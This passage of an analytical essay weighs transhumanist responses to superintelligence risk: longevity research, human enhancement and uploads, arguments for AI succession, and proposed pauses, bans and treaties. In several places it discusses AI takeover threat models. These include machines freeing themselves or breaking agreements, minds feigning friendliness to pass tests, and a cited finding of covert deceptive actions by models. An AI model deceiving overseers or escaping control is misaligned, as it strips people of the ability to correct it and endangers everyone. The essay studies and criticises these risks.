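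Wood is executive director of the Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, which funds experiments on mice. It wants to double the remaining lifespan of ordinary mice that are 18 months old. These mice live to about 30 months on average, so treated mice would have to reach 42 months. In human terms, people who began treatment at 50 would live to 110 instead of 80. The foundation combines several treatments that repair damage, such as removing cells that no longer divide, because it expects that damage can be removed without understanding exactly how it arises.

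The foundation's first project ran from 2023 to 2025 and tested four treatments. Wood reports that their effects added up, but that the mice fell short of the target. A second project, now in a pilot phase, will test eight treatments. These can be combined in 256 ways, including no treatment, so the researchers will have to choose which combinations to try. The experiments also can't be sped up. If a treatment doubles the mice's remaining lives, it takes two years just to reach the new average lifespan, and the foundation also wants to measure the longest-lived tenth. Wood thinks success is more likely to come from a third project, by the end of 2030.

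He offers an illustrative timetable for people after that. By 2035, affordable treatments would take at least five years off the biological age of healthy people who are biologically 60 or older, and by 2040 at least ten. An adult's risk of dying roughly doubles every eight years, so if biological age predicts death as well as chronological age does, a five-year reduction would cut the yearly death rate by about 35% and a ten-year reduction by about 58%. A cut of that size would considerably lengthen the best wait in Bostrom's model.

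The mouse results give only modest support to this timetable. Many treatments that work in mice fail in people, and Wood concedes that the two species accumulate damage in different ways. He goes too far when he writes that even partial success in mice would be "decisive evidence" that ageing is tractable without superintelligence, since it would be good evidence about ageing in mice but weaker evidence about ageing in people.

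Wood's argument about data is better. He thinks that progress on ageing is slow mainly because nobody has tested enough treatments together, and that a more capable AI would not change this. DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes relied on structures biologists had collected over five decades. If he is right, a superintelligence would also have to wait for experiments on ageing, though it might design better ones. People who want to hurry AI to save the dying would then gain less time than they expect, and could start on the experiments now.

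It is unclear whether success would slow AI companies down. Wood acknowledges that profit, rivalry between countries and personal prestige also drive them, and he offers no measurement of how much fear of ageing contributes. A chief executive racing a competitor would probably keep racing even if researchers made mice live much longer. Progress on ageing seems more likely to change the minds of transhumanists, who care about it most, and of voters who have heard that only AI can save their parents. Wood presents the work as a complement to AI regulation and selective pauses, which is sensible given how uncertain the effect is. He also ends by asking readers to donate to his foundation, so he has an interest in persuading them.

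Yudkowsky and Soares recommend brain preservation for people who are dying now and cannot wait for any of this. They argue that any AI able to make people immortal could almost surely restore someone from a well-preserved brain, so a patient who chooses preservation can wait for a safe AI without risking anyone else's life. Nobody has revived a preserved human brain, and nobody knows whether present methods keep everything that makes up a person. Preservation is therefore clearly the better bet only for someone who shares Yudkowsky's view of the danger.

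### Whether smarter people would come in time

Ben Goertzel expects human-level AI by about 2029. Children selected as embryos in 2026 would be toddlers then. If More is right that the great surge will come around mid-century, they would be starting their careers when it comes. Narrow AI could make genetic scores more accurate and brain maps cheaper, but the children would still take just as long to grow up.

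Genetic selection can therefore produce alignment researchers before superintelligence arrives only if something holds AI development back for a generation. Yudkowsky accepts this, since he wants an international treaty to impose such a delay and would use the time partly to make humans smarter. A transhumanist who opposes any halt can still support embryo selection for the children's sake, but cannot expect it to give much protection against superintelligence.

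Smarter people could also make AI more dangerous. A gifted child may grow up to build AI rather than study alignment, especially since AI companies pay extremely well. If enhancement doubled the number of brilliant researchers, and they divided between alignment and AI development as researchers do now, both fields would move faster. Yudkowsky's hope requires that extra intelligence help more with alignment than with building AI, perhaps because smarter people see sooner that a safety plan won't work. This is plausible, but his own career is a reason to doubt it, since he was already very clever in 1997, when he designed a machine that he later concluded would have killed everyone.

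Brain research also risks speeding up AI development. Scientists working towards whole brain emulation could use what they learnt about the cortex to design a more powerful AI. They would probably manage this before they could emulate a brain, since an AI can use one principle from the cortex without preserving anybody's memories. This objection was stronger when AI developers seemed stuck. They have since made great progress without a detailed map of any mammal's brain, so ideas from brain research might now make less difference. The objection barely applies to embryo selection, because knowing which genetic variants to select reveals almost nothing about how to build a mind. Treatments for ageing don't offer AI developers much either.

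### Whether they would stay friendly

Starting out human doesn't guarantee that an enhanced person will be kind. Tyrants have all been human, and many ordinary people behave worse when nobody can punish them. Yudkowsky says only that a lot of people start out friendly, so someone would have to pick them out. An ambitious candidate could pass the tests by pretending to be friendly, just as an AI might. But people have long experience of judging one another, and an examiner could look into a candidate's friends, enemies and decades of past conduct.

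The gentler methods of enhancement are also easier to trust. Someone who gained 7 IQ points through embryo selection would still have intelligence and motives well within the human range. Large numbers of such people, with different parents and different opinions, could monitor one another. An upload that has rewritten parts of its own mind is a new kind of being, and Blackford's worry about radical enhancement applies fully to it, because it might be delighted with changes that its earlier self would have hated.

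Yudkowsky's hundred uploads are supposed to catch this by watching one another, but they could miss a gradual change in their values. If each round of changes shifts a mind's values by an amount too small to notice, and everyone then adopts the changes, the watchers' values shift too. Each round looks harmless compared with the last, but after fifty rounds the whole group may want something that none of them wanted at the beginning.

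They could guard against this by leaving some of the hundred unmodified and comparing every later version with them. The comparison would work well for the first few rounds. Later, the unmodified uploads would be judging a mind much cleverer than their own, which might know exactly what they hoped to hear. AI developers would be in the same position with a superintelligence. The group would do better to stop while the unmodified uploads could still follow what the modified ones were thinking, even if that meant solving alignment with minds only somewhat better than the best human ones.

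## Accepting AI as humanity's successor

Enhancement and uploading would fill the future with minds that had once been human or had human parents. Some writers argue that the future could be good without this connection, even if machines replaced humanity, and that people could regard those machines as parents regard the children who will outlive them. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls supporters of replacement "AI successionists". According to *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), their ideas have gradually gained momentum in recent years.

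### Moravec's mind children

The best-known statement of the view is *Mind Children* (1988), by Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University. In passages collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec’s*, he predicts that machines will become as complex as people within a century and eventually surpass everything we know. He writes that the human race will have been "usurped by its own artificial progeny", but insists that this future is "not oblivion".

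Moravec based his forecast on cultural evolution. People pass on information through culture as well as through genes, and inventions such as movable type have made culture evolve much faster. He compared the next step to a theory of the origin of life in which clay crystals were the first things to reproduce. In this theory, carbon molecules at first helped the crystals copy themselves and later displaced them. Moravec argued that human bodies have likewise carried culture so far, but machines could soon carry it without them.

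Nobody lost anything when carbon displaced clay, because clay crystals, unlike people, have no interests. So even if Moravec was right about what will happen, he still had to show that it would be good.

He came closer to doing so in a later book, *Robot*. In a passage quoted by The Futurist (1999), he writes that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values" and are in that sense children of our minds. If they did, a world of such machines would keep much of what people care about. But Moravec took for granted the shared values that alignment researchers are trying to achieve. He also expected some people to upload themselves, so his postbiological world includes both uploaded people and robots. People who upload might survive the change, unlike those whom robots replace.

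### Hanson on strange descendants

Robin Hanson makes a more detailed argument in his Quillette essay *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He says that evolved creatures tend to be wary of rivals who live alongside them, and to favour their own descendants, even very different ones. Future AIs don't exist yet, so they are not yet anyone's rivals. People will make them and pass on to them such things as laughter, friendship, law and liberty. Hanson concludes that they will be "literally our descendants", and that fighting them because they are strange would be an evolutionary mistake.

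Hanson compares fear of AI with a fear of space settlers. Someone might argue that nobody should leave Earth, because the settlers would eventually outnumber those who stayed and might kill them. Hanson thinks this is a mistake, since there is no rival group to oppose before anyone has left, and the settlers will be descendants of people now on Earth. That is a good answer to someone who merely dislikes being outnumbered, but it doesn't help if the settlers are likely to come back and kill everyone within a few years, because they would also kill all the descendants who had stayed on Earth.

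In Overcoming Bias' *Who Are Your "Descendants"?*, Hanson says he means the word "descendants" literally. In his general theory of selection, a descendant is a later thing that resembles an earlier one because the earlier one caused it. By this definition, if you kick a pebble and it knocks another along, the second pebble's motion descends from yours. A novel also descends from your novel if its author has read yours. Hanson writes that these descendants are not very valuable because they inherit little or soon die out. The ones most worth indulging inherit many features, need support, are likely to spread widely, and do the least harm to other descendants. He thinks advanced AIs will do well by this standard because they are absorbing nearly all of human culture.

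One reader replied that people care about their children because of instinct and tradition, neither of which makes them care about AIs, and that calling AIs descendants doesn't change this. The reply is right about how most people feel, though feelings can change. Hanson's own list raises a more serious difficulty, because an AI that wiped out humanity would kill everyone's children and so do enormous harm to other descendants. Hanson considers this unlikely, and his argument supports welcoming AIs that live alongside people much better than it supports accepting extinction.

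Transhumanists also have little reason to defer to natural selection. They hope to end ageing whether or not that would help anyone's genes to spread, and More says that they owe human nature no allegiance. Parents can accept that their children will outlive them partly because they are going to die anyway. Someone who hopes to be alive in a thousand years is trying to avoid being replaced by the next generation, and can hardly cite that process as a reason to make way for machines.

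Hanson's strongest point is his objection to control. He describes the aligned AIs that worried people demand as "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". If people in 1600 had been able to fix the values of all later generations, the world might still burn heretics. This is a fair warning against permanently building today's opinions into machines, but it doesn't settle how different from ours a mind could be and still be an improvement on us, as our own descendants might be.

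### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who interviews scientists and philosophers about what should come after humanity, wants people to choose their replacement carefully. At a symposium in a San Francisco mansion, he proposed that the goal of advanced AI should be an intelligence so powerful and wise that people would "gladly prefer" it to determine the future of life. He said he was not interested in "AGI that eternally serves as a tool for humanity", according to the opening of a news report on the event, reprinted by the Center for Genetics and Society.

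Faggella's standard would rule out a paperclip maximiser. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* cites him when it notes that some successionists explicitly oppose the torment and destruction of humans. But people would disagree about which AI they would gladly prefer. Vox reports that at an invitation-only symposium on the idea, the former congressman Brad Carson protested that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. The standard is also hard to apply in time, because nobody can judge how wise a superintelligence is before building it, and afterwards an unworthy one might not accept being judged unworthy.

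Mindplex's reviewer of January's debate between Yudkowsky and his old friends holds a gentler version of the view. He is convinced that the future belongs to superintelligence, and wants people to accept this by thinking of AIs as conscious persons, "our mind children". But he hopes for peaceful coexistence and wants people to treat AIs as part of humanity.

### From minds that matter to replacement

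These writers differ in their details, but an argument for accepting replacement can be put together from assumptions that many transhumanists share:

1. A life is worth living because of what the mind can do and feel. Its species and the material of its body don't matter in themselves.
2. A machine could have a mind that does and feels these things, perhaps to a far greater degree than any human.
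3. A future that contained only machines could therefore be as good as one with humans in it, or better.
4. It would therefore not have to be a loss if machines replaced humanity.

Most transhumanists accept the first step because they are willing to leave their own biology behind. Functionalism supports the second. The third follows if "could" is read as a claim about what is possible rather than a prediction about the machines companies will actually build.

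The fourth step does not follow. Losing your house in a fire is still a loss, even if a neighbour builds a better one. On a person-affecting view, people now alive would lose everything, and the happiness of machines that don't yet exist couldn't make up for it. The argument therefore needs an impersonal view, on which a good enough future might outweigh the deaths of everyone now living.

Even on an impersonal view, replacement would be best only if humans and machines couldn't both flourish. The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so a machine civilisation that used all the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving the Earth to people. Someone who cared only about the total amount of value might still want that last fraction for the machines. Anyone who gave the slightest extra weight to people who already exist would let them keep it. (Real machines might not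 be so generous, but that is a reason to fear them, not a reason to approve of what they would do.)

### Consideration, coexistence and extinction

Successionism is appealing partly because people easily confuse it with more modest claims, such as the claim that an AI may deserve moral consideration. If a machine can suffer, tormenting it is wrong, just as tormenting a dog is wrong. But people can care about the welfare of machines, as they do about that of dogs, without being willing to let humanity die out for them.

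Ray Kurzweil predicts that people will come to treat AI as conscious whether or not anyone proves it is. Mindplex's reviewer finds this very encouraging, and makes a point of thanking his AI friends and saying goodbye to them. Such courtesy is fine, but the prediction is also a reason to worry, because people who no longer wanted evidence could make large sacrifices for a machine that felt nothing.

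Natasha Vita-More wants humans and AIs to adapt to each other. Mindplex describes this as a "bilateral relationship" built on trade and mutual concessions, and warns that AIs will find ways to free themselves if people treat them as slaves. The Human+ AI Project lists "bidirectional alignment" as a topic for further discussion, alongside cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine gradually infers a person's preferences by observing and asking questions. Only the person's preferences count in this technique, so it is not bilateral in Vita-More's sense. A bilateral arrangement would require the machine to have interests of its own, and developers could avoid much of the conflict by not giving it interests that clash with ours.

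The warning about slaves applies to agreements too, because AIs that could free themselves against our wishes could also break their agreements, and people could not enforce them. Negotiation works when each side can withhold something the other needs. It would therefore be wise to settle the terms while people are still the stronger party, or to delay building machines that would have no reason to keep to those terms.

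A plan to coexist with AI, whatever its weaknesses, aims for humans to survive. Someone can support full legal rights and generous concessions for conscious AIs and still regard human extinction as the worst thing that could happen.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, Scott Alexander, a writer who worries about AI risk, distinguishes "handoverism" from "true successionism." True successionism, which he calls very bad, would let AIs kill humans or override their interests. Handoverism would put aligned AIs in charge because they might serve human interests better than human rulers do. In one of his examples, voters can elect an AI that cannot lie and wants only to serve them. In another, each citizen has an AI representative that votes as the citizen would with more time and information.

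Everyone could still live happily after humanity handed power to AIs, so critics shouldn't call it extinction. But it is a much bigger step than electing a president, because people could probably never take the power back. Alexander concedes that relying on AI soldiers loyal to democracy would be "more final" than relying on human ones. His examples also assume the AIs are already aligned.

### A future with nobody in it

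Machines that succeed humanity might not be conscious. In his 2014 book on superintelligence, Bostrom imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody to enjoy them, and called it a Disneyland without children. If humanity let unconscious machines replace it, everything that mattered would be gone, however impressive the machines were.

The neuroscientist Anil Seth thinks this danger is real. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, he disputes the assumption that the right computation is enough for consciousness, and argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He considers real artificial consciousness unlikely along current lines of development, but more plausible if AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. His view conflicts with the functionalism that most transhumanists accept, and nobody has an experiment that would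 decide between them. Asking the machines wouldn't help much, because a language model trained on human writing learns to describe feelings whether or not it has any.

Successionists can make their support conditional on the machines being conscious. The cosmologist Martin Rees seems to, judging by the subtitle of Faggella's interview *Martin Rees*, "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". But nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious, and a mistake would be permanent. If people survive alongside the machines, at least some future minds will certainly be conscious, which is a strong reason for coexistence even for someone who thinks the machines are probably conscious too.

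### The people who would have to die

If machines killed everyone now alive, they would violate the right to life, the most basic of the rights from which Sandberg derives morphological freedom. Only the person concerned may choose to become something else or to stop living. A vote wouldn't change this. Haggstrom thinks that a solid majority might be entitled to accept a risk on everyone's behalf, but a majority that voted for certain death would be killing the minority.

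There is little sign that such a majority exists. The polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about futures that AI companies regard as utopian. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that Americans do not see these futures as desirable, even though most of them include humans.

Humanity could also disappear without anyone being killed, if people had fewer and fewer children and left the world to machines over a few centuries. *Are ‘mind children’ the future of reproduction?* (Spinney, 2026) describes a Silicon Valley dinner at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. He expected people to upload themselves instead. If everyone freely made that choice, the objection about consent would fail. It would still matter whether the uploads were conscious,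 and whether they or any other successors cared about anything worth caring about.

### Strange minds and worthless ones

Yudkowsky agrees with successionists that a mind doesn't have to be human to have value, but he denies that every powerful mind has it. In his 2009 essay "Value Is Fragile", he argued that a good future depends on many separate things that people care about, and that losing just one could ruin it. For example, a machine that had nearly all human values but never got bored might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. The machine would be conscious and even happy, but most people would see that future as a terrible waste.

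People in 1600 would find much of modern life shocking, but like us, they got bored, loved their children and were curious about the world. Our values grew out of theirs through argument and experience. A machine that started out without curiosity or affection would have no reason to acquire them in the same way.

Hanson can answer that AIs are learning these things from human culture. They certainly learn to write about them, but Yudkowsky and Goertzel disagree about whether training makes a machine care about them. A successionist therefore can't avoid the problem of alignment by saying that the machines don't have to obey us, because somebody would still have to make sure they turned out well.

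Yudkowsky may overestimate how easily a future goes wrong. A civilisation without a sense of humour would be poorer, but hardly worthless. Still, his example shows that a mind can be intelligent, conscious and contented without being a good successor.

### De Garis's war

In *The Artilect War* (2005), the AI researcher Hugo de Garis forecast that a war over whether to build "artilects" would kill billions of people later this century. "Artilect" is his word for an artificial intellect vastly greater than a human one. The people he calls Cosmists want to build artilects and regard it as humanity's destiny. Terrans want to stop the Cosmists because artilects might exterminate humanity. A third group hopes to escape the choice by turning themselves into artilects, one component at a time.

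De Garis expects war because the Terrans will have to attack while the Cosmists are still only human. Once artilects exist, humans will be unable to defeat them. The Cosmists can foresee the attack and will arm themselves. He gets his figure of billions of deaths by extrapolating the growth in the death tolls of major wars from Napoleon's time to the twentieth century.

The estimate is weak because no war since 1945 has come close to continuing that trend. The two sides also don't live in separate countries with their own armies, and the Terrans could get what they wanted through elections or a treaty. His point about timing is better, because people who believe a project will kill them, and that they will soon be unable to stop it, have a strong motive to use force early.

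De Garis and Goertzel debated their disagreement in 2026. If Goertzel is right that superintelligence could arrive by about 2030, a mass movement of Terrans would hardly have time to form and arm itself, although rival governments already have armies.

Émile P. Torres raises the possibility of conflict in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (2026). Torres argues that advocates of a world run by AIs haven't thought hard enough about the transition, which nearly all of the 8.3 billion people on Earth would oppose. That number is rhetorical, but the objection applies to Alexander's handover as well as to replacement, because a handover can be peaceful only if the losers accept it. Torres presents the conflict as a description of what might happen, and supports only debate and persuasion.

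### What organised transhumanism says

None of the movement's founding documents calls for humanity's replacement. The Transhumanist Declaration supports the well-being of all sentience, including humans, animals and future artificial intellects, and treats preserving life and health as an urgent priority. A machine that killed people to make room for itself would violate both commitments. More's principles treat technology as a means to better lives and never as an end in itself, which is close to the opposite of Faggella's proposal.

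The documents are partly compatible with successionism. Bostrom's FAQ allows a posthuman to be a machine that was never human, and in his March 1998 draft he called the extinction of "intelligent life" a tragedy, which wouldn't occur if intelligent machines survived. Both texts date from a time when transhumanists mostly expected to become posthuman themselves, so they had little need to say that humans should survive the process.

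Torres (2026), a harsh critic of the movement, agrees in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that most of its members reject replacement by machines that have no connection with us, and want posthumans to be transformed versions of human beings. Sam Altman, for instance, wrote in a 2017 blog post quoted by The Nation's *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* that humanity could be a "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away, or it could merge with the machines, which is what he wanted. A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. In October 2026, Elon Musk used the same image more cheerfully, writing that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a biological bootloader. Many readers took him to be endorsing replacement, although he didn't say what should happen to people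 afterwards.

Torres still counts most of these people as "pro-extinctionist", because the biological species would disappear once posthumans took over. Torres calls the hope that both could live side by side the "coexistence view", and finds it implausible, since posthumans would see ordinary humans as useless consumers of resources. That is a serious practical worry, and Yudkowsky has much the same one about machines. But "extinction" covers very different events here. The species would end without anyone dying if every human freely chose to become posthuman, but it would also end if machines killed eight billion people, which is the kind of outcome the Declaration was meant to prevent.

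## Pauses and bans, and what they would mean for liberty

Governments could keep machines from replacing humanity by stopping companies from building them. Since 2023, campaigners and politicians have proposed measures ranging from a voluntary six-month pause by laboratories to a worldwide treaty with no end date. Transhumanists who agree that superintelligence is dangerous can still disagree about these proposals, because most of the measures would give an authority power to stop other people's research.

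### What the proposals would stop

| Proposal | What it would stop | When the halt would end |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 | After at least six months |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | When scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty | Advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it, and research into better algorithms | No fixed date |
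| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026: the ban | Superintelligence, and any system with a "precursor" trait | Never, unless Congress changes the law |
| The same Act: the pause | Systems whose training takes 10²⁵ or more operations | When a new federal department has its staff and has set clear rules |

The Future of Life Institute published the letter when GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,000 industry leaders and scientists signed it, including Elon Musk, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office. They wanted all the key developers to join a pause that outsiders could verify, and asked governments to impose one if the laboratories would not act quickly, but no leading laboratory paused.

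Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, pioneers of modern AI, were among those who signed the Statement. They want a prohibition to last until there is strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably", as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026). The Statement leaves open who would judge whether scientists agreed and how the prohibition would be enforced.

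Yudkowsky and Soares make much more specific proposals in their book. They suggest making it illegal to own more than eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring, and also illegal to publish research into more efficient AI techniques. If a country started building an unmonitored data centre, other countries would ask it to stop, and would destroy the data centre if it refused.

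Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, introduced their bill on 23 September 2026. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the new department (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would begin at 10²⁵ operations, roughly the frontier in early 2023, since outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act uses the same threshold, but only to impose extra duties on developers.

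Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. The department could order a company to disconnect, modify or disable a dangerous system, and companies could forfeit assets, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill was still in committee in November. If it hasn't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to introduce it again. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass, although some current employees of AI companies endorsed it.

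A similar British bill has even less chance of passing. The campaign group ControlAI drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill. Such bills very rarely become law, as Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* points out.

### The precursor traits

The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, which would have banned a machine that was only as able as a person. By the time they introduced the bill, a system had to exceed human performance across most domains, according to the press release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Both versions also cover any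 system that could disempower humanity.

The bill also bans systems with any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, so the narrower definition matters less than it seems. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that showed even one of six traits. These include the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also lists a system's capacity to deceive humans, to modify its own functions, and to give "uplift" to people designing nuclear, chemical or biological weapons.

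The bill's sponsors say that today's models can hack into computers and automate AI research. Reason concludes that, by their own description, the bill would outlaw AI already in use at the leading laboratories, which seems right. The covert actions that OpenAI and Apollo Research found also look very much like deceiving humans.

Casar could answer that he wants companies to remove these abilities under the department's supervision. But the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Since developers can't reliably predict a model's abilities before they train it, anyone who trains a large one might be acting recklessly. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI. The present bill mentions recursive self-improvement once without defining it, so a narrower law would still have to specify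 how much help from AI a human researcher could accept.

### Implants, uploads and medical AI

None of the proposals targets brain implants. Paralysed people could keep using a device that turns attempted finger movements into text, because it needs nothing close to a superintelligence. The proposals would hinder Kurzweil's plan to merge with AI, because people could have the implant but not the superhuman AI it was meant to connect to.

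Uploading is a more awkward case. An upload of an ordinary person would match human performance in every domain, so it would have been a superintelligence under the sponsors' early definition if a court accepted that an emulated brain was an AI system. Under the later definition, an upload running at normal speed would not count, but one that thought a thousand times faster might. An upload could also show at least two precursor traits, since it could lie and edit its own software. The department would supervise the destruction of banned superintelligences, and destroying an upload might kill someone. But nobody is close to uploading a person, so Congress would have plenty of time to write an exception.

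The treaty's limit on chips would restrict uploading. A top AI chip of 2024 manages roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. By Sandberg and Bostrom's lower estimate, running one uploaded person would take 10¹⁸ calculations a second, and so about a thousand chips. That is 125 times the number that anyone could own without monitoring. The international authority might well allow it, but the uploaded person could then live only with official permission. Yudkowsky's own plan for a hundred cautious uploads would need about 100,000 chips.

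Most medical AI is specialised and would fall outside the letter, the Statement and the treaty. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that his bill would not pause all AI systems and that he hoped the technology would bring "medical breakthroughs". The weapons clause could still cause trouble for gene therapy, because many gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into cells, and a model good at designing those viruses might also help someone design a dangerous one. A careful law would compare what a biologist could do with and without the model, and would let hospitals and vaccine makers use it under supervision.

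### Where transhumanists stand

The movement's organisations have made general commitments that could support either side of the debate over a pause. The Transhumanist Declaration, which Humanity+ has adopted, calls for people to deliberate about "how best to reduce risks and expedite beneficial applications". One of the U.S. Transhumanist Party's three core ideals is to use science, technology and rational discourse to reduce existential risks. A member could cite either text to support a pause that made AI safer, or to oppose one that delayed a cure for ageing.

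Individual transhumanists have been clearer. Ray Kurzweil declined to sign the March 2023 letter. He wrote that "more powerful than GPT-4" was too vague a criterion to be practical, that those who paused might fall far behind those who refused, and that AI offered great benefits in medicine and other fields. He thought people could address the signatories' worries in a more tailored way. Yudkowsky also declined, because he thought the letter asked for too little. In an essay for *Time* that month, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

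David Wood supports selective pauses alongside regulation. Max More prefers liability law to either, and Ben Goertzel would speed up development. In a 2007 book chapter, James Hughes compared controlling dangerous technologies to arms control, and argued for regulating biotechnology and nanotechnology through a global body instead of giving them up. The argument fits his democratic transhumanism, though he was not writing about today's AI.

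In a 2023 interview, Bostrom said it would be "tragic" if people never developed advanced AI, and that he had begun to worry slightly about a permanent ban. Some opponents of AI regulation announced that he had changed sides. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, showed in *Bostrom Goes Unheard* that this was misleading, because Bostrom also said that people were still not worried enough. Bostrom feared that public concern would act like "a big wrecking ball" that nobody could steer.

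Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute agreed with Bostrom about the stakes. He wrote in 2022 that the institute's leaders thought never building human-level AI would be the worst catastrophe in history. But he considered it much likelier that people would do too little about the risk from AI than too much. He and Bostrom therefore disagree mainly about which mistake societies tend to make and how dangerous AI is. Mowshowitz would rather never build it than accept a 50% risk of extinction, but would accept some risk above 2%.

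### Controlling chips, research and other countries

Max More considers the power needed to enforce a halt a danger in itself. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil also argued that giving up whole fields of technology would require a totalitarian government and would drive the work underground, though he accepted narrow bans on particular dangerous designs. The amount of power needed for enforcement depends largely on what officials have to monitor.

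Chips are the easiest thing to control because they are physical objects, a few companies make nearly all the advanced ones, and a large data centre uses as much electricity as a town. A separate bill that Sanders introduced in March 2026 would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed laws to protect the public from AI (U.S. Senate, 2026). Inspectors could enforce this without reading people's private messages.

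But the amount of computing used to train a model may be a poor measure of its danger, which would weaken the case for limits based on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in "Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier" (December 2026) that better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in models' capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Public estimates of training computation had typically been too high, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a model exceeds a threshold.

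A fixed threshold also covers less as algorithms improve. Ho and colleagues estimated in "A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks" (December 2025) that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years, the latter below the bill's threshold for the pause.

Officials could lower the limit each year, but they would eventually be regulating ordinary businesses and then home computers. They could define the limit by what a system can do, as the precursor clause does, but they might not learn that a system was illegal until somebody had built it. Or they could restrict research into algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose. This would restrict liberty more seriously than anything else in the proposals, because it would make it illegal to publish some mathematics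 and computer science. It conflicts directly with More's principle of an open society.

Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. If researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, a limit on chips would slow them down without any censorship. A limit that slowed them enough would remove the need to police ideas.

A government that could grant or refuse permission for the most important new technology might misuse that power. Blaze Media's *Bern notice*, an opinion column, accepts that advanced AI could be a serious threat but warns that a cabinet-level department would politicise decisions about it. A president could favour companies that supported him, or demand that models avoid criticising him. A law could reduce this danger by requiring independent commissioners, published reasons for decisions and a right of appeal to a court.

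International enforcement is even more dangerous. In his 2023 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs. This follows if a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, because even a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. But someone who puts the risk from AI at 5% should find the proposal alarming. The strike would certainly kill people, and if the target country had nuclear weapons, it might cause the kind of catastrophe the treaty was meant to prevent.

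### Arms control and the people at risk

Supporters of a treaty point out that governments already restrict dangerous technologies without becoming totalitarian. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but more than sixty years later only nine do. Inspectors visit nuclear sites and civilian chemical plants in many countries without most citizens ever noticing.

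Arms control treaties have a mixed record. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system, and then secretly ran an enormous germ weapons programme. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built a bomb. Countries have also used force against nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. These strikes did not start a nuclear war, but neither Iraq nor Iran had a nuclear weapon to fire back.

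Nuclear treaties can also survive some failures. The world has lived with North Korea's bomb for twenty years, but on Yudkowsky's view one uncontrolled superintelligence would be enough to kill everyone, so an AI treaty would have to work much better than the nuclear one. Countries would also give up more by joining, because a powerful AI could earn them money, unlike a warhead. But a country convinced of the danger would have a selfish reason to comply that it doesn't have with nuclear weapons, because no government gains from a machine that would kill its own citizens.

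A government that stops a dangerous laboratory also protects liberty, because other people have a right not to be killed. Even most libertarians accept that police may stop someone from building a bomb in a block of flats. This argument shows that restricting AI isn't always tyranny, but it doesn't justify every restriction. The police still may not search every flat in the city each night for bombs. By the same reasoning, licensing the few companies that train the largest models is easier to defend than banning the publication of algorithms, which would affect thousands of researchers who endanger nobody on their own.

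### How a pause could backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying the benefits of AI. Eight depend heavily on how the pause is designed.

| How the pause could backfire | Which proposals are most exposed |
|---|---|
| It comes too early, and people then refuse to pause when it would help | The 2023 letter |
| New rules create paperwork without reducing the danger | The Ban Act |
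| Work moves underground or to less careful countries | The Ban Act, until other countries join |
| The armed forces are exempt and take over the research | Any national ban with such an exemption |
| Some countries cheat, or accuse others of cheating | The treaty |
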